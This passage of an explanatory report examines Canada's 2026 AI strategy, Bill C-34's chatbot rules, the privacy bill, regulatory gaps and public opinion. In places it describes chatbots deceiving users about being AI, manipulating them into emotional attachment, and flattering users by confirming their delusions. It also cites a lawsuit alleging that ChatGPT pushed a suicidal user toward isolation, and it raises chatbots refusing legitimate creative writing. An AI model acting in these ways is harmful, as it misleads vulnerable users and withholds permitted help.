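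The strategy's first pillar, on protecting Canadians, promises new privacy and online safety laws, and the government introduced both bills within two weeks. The other measures under this pillar put few or no legal obligations on AI companies:

- $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute
- a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products
- work on watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated content
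- renewed funding for AI standards
- cooperation with leading AI companies and other countries against cyber and national security threats

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with an initial budget of $50 million over five years. The institute studies the risks of advanced AI and is supposed to test models. The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) promised "transparent evaluations" when he announced the strategy. The institute is not a regulator, so it can't force a company to hand over a model or delay a release, whatever its tests show.

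Other parts of the strategy get far more money. The government promised $700 million for computing power for smaller companies and $500 million for a fund to invest in Canadian technology firms. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI gets $50 million, as much as the safety institute. How much the two bills require of companies is a better measure of priorities than these sums, since computers are expensive and a law can be cheap to write.

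The strategy also praises LawZero, a Montréal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design and can oversee other AI systems. The government says it will support research into Canadian models "built with safety at their core", but the passage on LawZero gives no funding amount.

### Which chatbots Bill C-34 covers

Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill also has a separate set of rules for chatbots. The international law firm DLA Piper says in *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) that these rules go further than most existing laws elsewhere. A 2024 online harms bill had failed to pass.

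Under the first-reading text, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an AI system is a "chatbot service" if it meets five conditions:

- it communicates over the internet
- the public in Canada can reach it through a website or an app
- it holds conversations in ordinary language, with adaptive, human-like replies
- people could use it to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, such as a friendship, a romance or therapy
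- its developer or operator has not fully scripted its replies

The fourth condition depends on what a chatbot can do, regardless of how its maker markets it. ChatGPT almost certainly meets it, because people can and do treat it as a friend, even though OpenAI markets it as a general assistant. A customer-service chatbot built on a similar model might meet it too, but cabinet could exempt systems that serve only a particular purpose.

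The duties apply only to regulated chatbot services, which are those with a "significant" number of users. Cabinet would set that number later, and could also add a smaller service if it posed a significant risk of harm to people in Canada.

### What chatbot companies would have to do

The bill's central requirement is a "duty to act responsibly", which includes several specific obligations. Companies would have to take adequate measures to reduce the risk that their chatbots give users any of seven kinds of harmful content. These are sexual images shared without consent (including realistic deepfakes), child sexual abuse material, material that induces a child to self-harm, material used to bully a child, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorist or violent extremist content.

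They would also have to reduce the risk of four kinds of behaviour by the chatbot:

- posing as a human being, or otherwise deceiving users about being an AI
- posing as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional and giving advice that people might rely on
- using manipulative techniques to make users emotionally attached, in a way that may lead them to withdraw from other people or lose touch with reality
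- encouraging suicide, self-harm or serious violence

The crisis rule is more specific. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to self-harm or to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately. It would then have to direct the user to a suitable crisis service that is open at that moment and has a person to talk to.

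Elsewhere the bill says companies don't have to search their services for harmful content. But to follow the crisis rule, a company's system must check every conversation for signs of a crisis so that the chatbot can interrupt a suicidal user.

The bill would not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. Whether they should have to became a prominent question after the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The new regulator would have to publish guidelines on when a company should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) that somebody may be about to kill or seriously injure another person. Within three years, the minister would have to begin a review that recommends whether to make notification compulsory.

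The bill's best-known measure, the ban on accounts for children under 16, would apply only to social media. Cabinet would choose which services it covers, and the regulator could exempt those with adequate safeguards. Children could still use chatbots, although most Canadians support an under-16 ban for those too. Chatbot companies would have to add any child-protection features the regulator specified, and check users' ages if they had grounds to suspect that their service provided access to pornography.

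### A regulator with large fines

Part 2 of the bill would create the Digital Safety Commission of Canada, with three to five full-time members appointed by cabinet. The commission could summon witnesses, demand documents, send in inspectors and order a company to change what it was doing. Each regulated company would have to submit a digital safety plan describing its risks, its safeguards and how well they worked, and publish most of the plan. The commission could also give accredited researchers access to company data.

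A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. A company with revenue of $20 billion could pay up to $600 million for one violation, and each day that a violation continued would count as a separate one. A company would have a defence if it had taken proper care.

A company would face fines of up to $20 million or 5% of revenue if it defied an order from the commission, broke a formal undertaking, obstructed an investigation or gave false information. It would not be fined for weak safeguards if it cooperated with the commission. DLA Piper notes that the amounts are significantly lower than those in the government's earlier proposal.

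Under the Digital Safety Act in Part 1 of the bill, people harmed by a chatbot could make a submission to the commission about a chatbot's behaviour or a company's safeguards, but they would not get a new right to sue. The bill's formal complaints process, in which the commission can order a company to remove content, covers only sexual material on social media.

### What the bill leaves until later

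The bill lists 31 subjects on which the commission may make regulations, including the design features that would protect children, extra kinds of harmful chatbot behaviour and the contents of safety plans. Cabinet would decide how many users make a chatbot service large enough to regulate. It would also decide when each part of the law took effect.

The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reported that the regulator would take about 18 months to set up once Parliament approved the bill. If Parliament approves it in spring 2027, the regulator might be ready to enforce the chatbot rules in late 2028, more than three years after Leger's poll.

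The bill was still in committee in early December 2026. MPs had debated it over three days in October, and the Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The Liberals have a majority, so they can pass the bill without opposition support, but it still has to go through the remaining Commons stages and the Senate.

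### The dispute over censorship

Conservative MPs have focused on the bill's definition of hatred, according to MediaPolicy.ca. The bill covers content that expresses "detestation or vilification" of people on grounds such as race or religion and is likely to stir it up in others. The Conservatives want the bill to use the stricter criminal-law standard, which requires the hatred to be intense and extreme. Free-speech advocates add that companies facing very large fines will remove lawful posts to be safe.

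The government can reply that the bill sends nobody to prison and doesn't require platforms to remove hateful posts, since they could limit how widely the posts spread instead. Taylor Owen of McGill University asked Conservative MPs at the committee, "do I have a Charter right to receive amplified information?" (The Charter is the part of Canada's constitution that protects free expression.) His point is a good answer about recommendation algorithms, but a nervous company could still delete more than the law requires.

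The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* also says that the law would not require services to limit users' expression unreasonably or disproportionately. For chatbots, that claim goes further than the bill's text. The bill applies this safeguard to age checks and to social media companies' main duty to reduce harmful content. The sections on chatbots' harmful content and behaviour have no such clause, though the commission would have to take freedom of expression into account when it wrote regulations.

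The omission may matter little, because it isn't obvious that a chatbot's words are its user's expression. But people also use chatbots to write. A chatbot might refuse to help a novelist write a racist character's speech, even though the bill's definition of hatred depends on context and probably wouldn't cover the speech. An amendment extending the clause to chatbots would reduce this problem with little loss of safety.

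### The dispute over what is undecided

Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor and persistent critic of the bill, objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) that the bill leaves dozens of important questions to future regulations and relies on a commission that does not exist. One MP defended this in the October debate by saying that settling everything in the bill would take 1,500 pages, a claim Geist calls implausible.

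His main example is the social media ban. The government plans to start the ban first and grant exemptions later, so millions of people might have to prove their age to keep accounts on services that the commission would then exempt. Emily Laidlaw, a University of Calgary law professor who supports stronger rules, told the committee it would be better to delay the ban until the commission could assess safety plans.

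The ban does not cover chatbots, so that problem hardly affects them. Geist's broader objection does apply to them, and it resembles the old complaint about AIDA's "high-impact" systems. But Bill C-34 is much clearer than AIDA was. The bill itself sets out the crisis rule and the four harmful behaviours, so a company could start preparing for them now.

Leaving technical details to regulations also makes sense, because a government can update regulations faster than a law. AI is changing so quickly that safeguards written into an act in 2026 might be obsolete before it took effect. But that doesn't explain why the bill leaves out the user threshold. The European Union wrote a threshold of 45 million monthly users into its law on large online platforms, and Ottawa could have done something similar.

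### Is the bill only a first step?

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill was "an important first step" if the government worked out the details well. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer science professor in British Columbia, was more worried about chatbots that agree with whatever a user says, which can be dangerous for people with delusions.

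The bill's rule on manipulation would apply to a chatbot that used flattery to build an attachment that might cut the user off from reality, but probably not to one that confirmed a delusion without encouraging any attachment. The commission could add the second behaviour to the list by regulation, which is one advantage of leaving the list open.

A lawsuit described by The Canadian Press shows why the crisis rule would have to work throughout a long series of conversations. Kristie Carrier is suing OpenAI over the suicide of her daughter Alice in July 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT at first told Alice to seek help, but later echoed her distrust of helplines and pushed her towards isolation. No court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI had not responded to requests for comment. The bill would require a chatbot to interrupt the conversation every time a user expressed suicidal thoughts.

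A witness who supported regulation told the heritage committee that "twenty years of Big Tech's self regulation have failed", and Miller argued that platforms unable to meet a basic standard are a serious problem for society. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing note, quotes Children First Canada, which said the bill "shifts the burden to where it belongs", and UNICEF Canada, which called it a "thoughtful first step". Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told the committee that regulation should come with education about the online world and better access to mental health services.

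The case against self-regulation is strongest for social media, where companies have had two decades to deal with bullying and sexual exploitation. Widely used chatbots have existed only since late 2022, so companies have had less time to fix them or to show that they will do so without a law. The Carrier case and others like it are a reason not to wait another 15 years to find out whether they will.

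### The privacy bill

Five days after Bill C-34, Solomon introduced Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which the strategy had promised. It would replace the main part of the privacy law from 2000 and recognise privacy as a fundamental right, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). According to CFJC Today's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026), Solomon said people would gain a right to have information deleted, including deepfakes. The bill would also give people rights over automated decisions.

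Unlike C-27, the privacy bill has no AI act attached. The government has chosen to deal with AI through several laws on particular problems. The table compares the old proposal with the two new ones.

| | AIDA | Bill C-34 | Bill C-36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | June 2022 | 10 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| Main subject | High-impact AI systems | Social media and chatbots | Businesses' use of personal information |
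| Enforced by | The industry minister | Digital Safety Commission | Digital Safety Commission |
| Highest fine for a company | $25 million or 5% of revenue | $20 million or 5% of revenue | $25 million or 5% of revenue |
| Stage | Lapsed in January 2025 | In Commons committee, December 2026 | Not yet debated at second reading in July 2026 |

In its petition *Fix Bill C-36*, the digital-rights group OpenMedia welcomes the new rights but objects that the bill takes private-sector enforcement away from the independent Privacy Commissioner. The job would go to a commission appointed by cabinet. OpenMedia says the commission would report to Solomon, who is also trying to attract AI investment. Critics of AIDA made a similar complaint about Champagne.

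The privacy bill also depends on the online safety bill, Bill C-34, which creates the commission that would enforce both. Any delay to C-34 could therefore hold up the privacy bill. Geist estimates that the privacy law will not take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026).

### What would still be unregulated

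Even if Parliament passed both bills unchanged, Canada would have no law aimed at the most capable general models. A company could train one and release it in Canada without a licence, a safety test or a report to any federal agency. The strategy offers voluntary cooperation with the companies and testing by the AI Safety Institute, but no binding rules for these models. Champagne's 2023 amendments appear to be the last binding rules a federal government proposed for them.

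Bill C-34 would apply to the chatbots that companies build on these models, but it would cover only some of their dangers. Its seven categories of harmful content include instructions that help somebody commit a terrorist attack, but they leave out ordinary cybercrime, such as breaking into a company's computers for money. The bill also has little on AI agents. An agent that mistakenly deleted a customer's records while carrying out a task would not break any of the four rules on behaviour. The bill would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, because the public cannot reach them.

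The government has a reasonable case for leaving this gap for now. Nearly all of the most capable models come from abroad, and a testing institute can build the expertise that a future regulator would need. But this approach depends on companies cooperating voluntarily. If a developer refused to let the institute examine a model, or released it despite a bad result, Ottawa would have no AI law it could use to stop the developer.

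Some everyday uses of AI would also have no specific rules. The government warns in its strategy that AI will make consequential decisions about hiring, lending and health care. With the 2023 amendments, AIDA would have required companies to assess many such systems for harm and bias. The privacy bill would give people rights when a computer makes a decision about them, but a job applicant who never learns that software rejected her is unlikely to use those rights.

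Bill C-34 would require large social media services to label realistic AI-made images, video and audio where reasonable. It would not require the companies whose tools produce this content to watermark it, and it would not require labels on AI-written text.

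## Does public support on this scale change what governments do?

Support on this scale makes a law easier to pass, but it doesn't make a government act quickly. Canadian policy agreed with majority opinion only about half the time between 1994 and 2001, and politicians can most safely ignore the majority on issues that don't decide people's votes. AI has mostly been one of those issues since the Leger poll. Ottawa proposed rules for chatbots in June 2026, but the public had already wanted such rules for months, so something else probably explains the timing.

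### Where AI ranks

People can strongly support AI rules and still vote based on rents and grocery prices, in which case a party loses few votes by not regulating AI. Salience, or how important people consider an issue compared with others, therefore matters as well as support. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to choose the most important issues facing the country.

AI does badly on that measure. The table compares Ipsos' *Top Issues* (2025), a Nanos survey in CFJC Today's *Jobs, economy top voters’ priorities at the end of a turbulent 2025* (2025), two surveys by Abacus Data (the second described by Coletto), and a Research Co. survey from Fric and Fournier's *Carney Leads Poilievre on the Economy, Energy, and Even Crime* (2026).

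| Poll | What people chose | Leading answer | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, December 2025 | Top three issues | Affordability and healthcare | Outside the top ten |
| Nanos, December 2025 | Most important issue | Jobs and the economy, just over 20% | Outside the top five |
| Abacus, April 2026 | Top federal priorities | Cost of living, 66% | 7% |
| Abacus, November 2026 | Most important issues | Cost of living, 63% | Outside the top five |
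| Research Co., November 2026 | Single most important issue | Relations with the United States, 26% | Not listed separately |

If Ipsos offered AI as a choice, it must have had less support than the tenth issue on the list, which had 11%. In the Research Co. poll, anyone who said AI is among the 17% who named something other than the five leading issues. Abacus had only just added AI to its list in April, when AI ranked below climate change and inequality.

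The Liberal government also has little to fear from voters soon, because it has a majority and the next election need not come until 2029. The Conservatives, the main opposition party, are unlikely to attract people who want strict AI rules, since Conservative voters are the least keen on such rules. Coletto told CityNews in January 2026 that the NDP had an opening to protect people's ability to earn a living without trying to stop AI. By June the party's parliamentary leader, Don Davies, was calling the government "asleep at the switch" on AI, according to Global News. NDP criticism puts some pressure on the Liberals, but much less than a threat from the Conservatives would.

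### The public as a thermostat

Political scientists have a model of how opinion and policy affect each other over time. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, compare the public to a thermostat, which calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. The first half of the model is:

demand for more policy = the amount people want − the amount they have

If a government raises spending towards the level people want, demand for more should fall. If it spends too much, demand becomes negative and people want cuts. The second half describes the government's response, here in simplified form:

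change in policy = responsiveness × salience × last year's demand + other causes

Salience ranges from 0 to 1 in this equation. At 0, even very large public demand has no effect on policy. "Other causes" include which party is in power.

Soroka and Wlezien tested the model on government spending. They took the share of people who said the government spent too little on something and subtracted the share who said it spent too much. In the American data, a $10 billion rise in defence spending (in 1996 dollars) lowered the difference by about 2.1 points.

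Soroka and Wlezien (2005) analyzed Canadian surveys from 1984 to 2002 in *Opinion Representation and Policy Feedback*. They found that Canadians noticed changes in government spending and adjusted their demands, and that policymakers followed those demands. Both effects were stronger in some policy areas than others.

The link between public opinion and policy may be weaker in Canada than in some other countries, partly because Canadians have to keep track of two levels of government. *Federalism and Public Responsiveness to Policy* found that provincial welfare spending affected people's demand for federal welfare spending as much as federal spending did. By the same logic, a good provincial AI law could reduce the pressure on Ottawa. The cabinet also controls what Parliament votes on. MPs from the governing party can bring the government down if it strays from public opinion, but they risk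 their own seats by doing so.

The 85% figure fits this model poorly because Leger asked whether governments should regulate AI, not whether they should do more than they do now. Someone satisfied with a new law would still answer yes. The figure might therefore stay the same even if Parliament passed everything on the government's list, so a government can't use it to judge when it has done enough.

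The McGill survey of late 2025 used a more suitable question, whether chatbot rules for young people should be stricter or looser. Net demand for stricter rules was 63 points. If the model also works for regulation, that number should fall once chatbot rules take effect, provided people notice them. They may not, since KPMG found so little awareness of Canada's existing rules. The model is also harder to test on regulation than on spending, because the amount of regulation can't be measured in a unit like the dollar.

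### How often the majority gets its way

In *Public Opinion and Policy Making in Canada 1994–2001*, Petry and Mendelsohn (2005) compared national survey results on 230 issues with what governments then did. Policy agreed with the majority on 49% of the issues, down from 69% between 1985 and 1993, under Brian Mulroney's government and its short-lived successor. They attribute the low rate mainly to public majorities that increasingly favoured a move to the right.

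A match rate of 49% doesn't mean public opinion had no influence. Governments may have followed the public on the issues it cared about most and made their own choices on the rest. A match doesn't prove influence either, since a government may have wanted the same thing all along. The figure also covers majorities of every size, so the rate could be higher for majorities as large as 85%.

AI would also be hard to score. As of December 2026, most Canadians want regulation and Canada has no general AI law, which looks like a mismatch between opinion and policy. If Parliament passes Bill C-34, a researcher could reasonably call that a match, because the respondents who told Leger they wanted regulation didn't say which rules they wanted.

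### A consultation in 30 days

Five weeks after Leger's poll came out, the federal government began its own public consultation on AI, which AI minister Evan Solomon called a "sprint". It ran from 1 to 31 October 2025, and a 28-member expert task force had the same month to make recommendations. Three of the 26 questions for the public were about safety and trust. The rest covered subjects such as research, adoption and building up Canadian AI companies.

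More than 160 people and organisations signed an open letter rejecting the process. They said it showed "serious disregard" for the public's known concerns, which included deepfakes, privacy, jobs and psychosis triggered by AI. Critics also thought the task force had too many people from industry. The letter's organisers announced a rival "people's consultation", which opened in January 2026 and took submissions until 15 March. They suggested questions about how AI had affected people's lives, but anyone could write about any issue they thought important.

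In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Scassa fairly criticises the deadline because the public got no extension and short deadlines favour people with time and resources. Even so, ISED, the federal industry department, counted over 11,300 participants, its highest number ever (*Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy*, 2026).

Those participants were not representative of the country. Only 18% of those who gave their age were 55 or older, compared with about 41% of Canadian adults. Quebec accounted for under 8% of those who gave a location for their organisation, though it has more than a fifth of the population. Older people and Quebecers were among the strongest supporters of regulation in Leger's poll, so the consultation probably underrepresented people who wanted regulation.

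### What the government said it heard

The department published its summary on 2 February 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Staff had used four AI models to sort about 64,600 answers into themes, and human reviewers checked the results. The summary reports calls for independent audits, risk-based certification and oversight bodies. It says many respondents were very sceptical of generative AI and demanded "strict regulation" with penalties for companies that broke the rules. It also describes participants as "divided" between optimism and scepticism.

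But the summary doesn't give the number of people who held any of these views. The technology news site BetaKit tried to measure this in *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation* by searching the answers for keywords. It found language about economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and about harms in 34.6%. Words related to ethics were the most common.

A keyword search matches both people who fear ethical harm and people who think the fear is silly. Even so, the near-tie is striking because so few of the questions were about safety. Questions about investment naturally draw answers about investment, but many of the people who wrote about harms must have raised them unprompted.

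The task force's experts disagreed more than the government's summary suggests. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the summary with the task force's 32 reports, using AI tools to summarise the reports. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow the use of AI, put Canadian firms at a disadvantage and target technology that Canada doesn't control. In Geist's view, the government's summary presented this dispute as agreement that trust is important.

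The strategy that followed in June included a certification programme but no general system of mandatory audits or penalties for AI. This could mean that the government listened to both sides, or that it took only the advice that was easier to follow.

### The pollsters' warning

Two pollsters had publicly questioned the government's direction before the summary came out. In CityNews' January story, Coletto described "some disconnect" between a government that was "very bullish on AI" and a public that wanted guardrails. He didn't think Canadians were hostile to AI. He said they saw its benefits, but for now they gave more weight to the risks.

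In Alex Kohut's survey, 60% gave high priority to a law on safe and ethical AI, 34% to making government more efficient, and 28% to attracting investment in AI research. The government's emphasis was much closer to the last two.

Kohut also doubted that the consultation would correct the problem. He thought its long list of open-ended questions would drive ordinary people away and leave those who could answer during office hours. The results only partly support him. Just over half of participants described themselves as interested Canadians, and 83% answered as individuals. But the average participant answered fewer than six of the 26 questions, so many people probably gave up or skipped most of them.

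Solomon's office replied that it had also sought advice from unions, researchers and civil society groups. By spring he was promising "light, tight, right" regulation. The April economic statement listed protecting Canadians first among the strategy's six pillars, and in June Solomon said the plan was "not about being a cheerleader". Experts told Global News that the government seemed to have recognised that it needed to pay more attention to public trust. These are signs that the government was responding to public opinion, though mostly in its statements.

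Ottawa's spending still went largely to promoting AI. LeBrun found $2.6 billion for AI-related programmes in the November 2026 budget, which also highlighted a $1.6 billion stake in the Canadian AI company Cohere. Hadrian Mertins-Kirkwood of the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank that had signed the open letter, called this a "very ideological commitment to AI adoption". But governments make most budget decisions many months ahead, so this budget isn't a fair test of whether Ottawa will respond to the autumn's jump in concern about AI. Soroka and Wlezien compare spending with the previous year's opinion for the same reason.

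### Why chatbot rules in June 2026?

The government promised an online harms bill before it had decided whether to include chatbots. On 7 May 2026, Narcity reported that the government was still considering the question, and five weeks later chatbots were included in Bill C-34.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leger finds 85% support for regulating AI |
| November–December 2025 | The McGill survey finds 69% want stricter chatbot rules for young people |
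| December 2025 | Australia's age limit for social media takes effect |
| February 2026 | A shooter kills several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia |
| By early May 2026 | US courts find Meta and Google liable for harms to children, and Manitoba plans to ban children from chatbots |
| 10 June 2026 | Ottawa introduces Bill C-34 |

Public support probably made chatbot rules politically safe once ministers wanted them. It can't explain the bill's timing by itself, because public demand had been steady since long before the bill. The shooting didn't create that demand, since the McGill survey preceded it.

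The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the most likely reason ministers wanted the rules. After the attack, it emerged that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account, and Solomon met the company to demand better safety measures. Miller later cited the shooting when he defended the bill in committee, according to MediaPolicy.ca. The bill also provides for guidelines on when companies should alert the police, which closely fits the case.

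A bill prompted only by the shooting should have done more about it. This one leaves open whether reporting a dangerous user will ever be compulsory, and many of its requirements address other problems, such as chatbots posing as doctors or encouraging unhealthy emotional attachment. Miller was also speaking nearly six months after he introduced the bill, and he mentioned suicide and self-harm alongside the shooting. A week before the bill was introduced, Solomon said the coming legislation was about protecting "children first and foremost", along with privacy and data.

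The case that the American verdicts influenced the bill is weaker. Leger's Andrew Enns suggested that the verdicts and Tumbler Ridge might explain public worry about children online, but his poll hadn't asked people for their reasons. No minister appears to have cited the verdicts as a reason for the bill. The verdicts may have made it harder for companies to argue that the harms were imaginary.

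Australia's example explains the ban on social media accounts for under-16s better than it explains the chatbot rules, because the federal government chose not to apply the ban to chatbots. Manitoba may have influenced those rules more. Premier Wab Kinew's plan covered both social media and chatbots, and Miller responded by insisting that social media was a federal responsibility. A national bill that left out chatbots would have given other provinces a reason to write their own rules.

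The order of events can rule out some explanations, but it can't show how much each of the others mattered. The shooting, the verdicts and Manitoba's plan all came within a few months, and ministers choose their public reasons partly to persuade. Cabinet papers or early drafts of the bill would be much better evidence, especially if they showed whether officials had planned to cover chatbots before February. Soroka and Wlezien similarly warn that, in their own results, politicians and the public may both be reacting to something else.

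The 85% support for regulation applied to the most capable general AI models as much as to chatbots, but the same government proposed no binding rules for those models. People had not blamed any Canadian disaster on the lack of such rules, and no bill already on the way could easily have included them.
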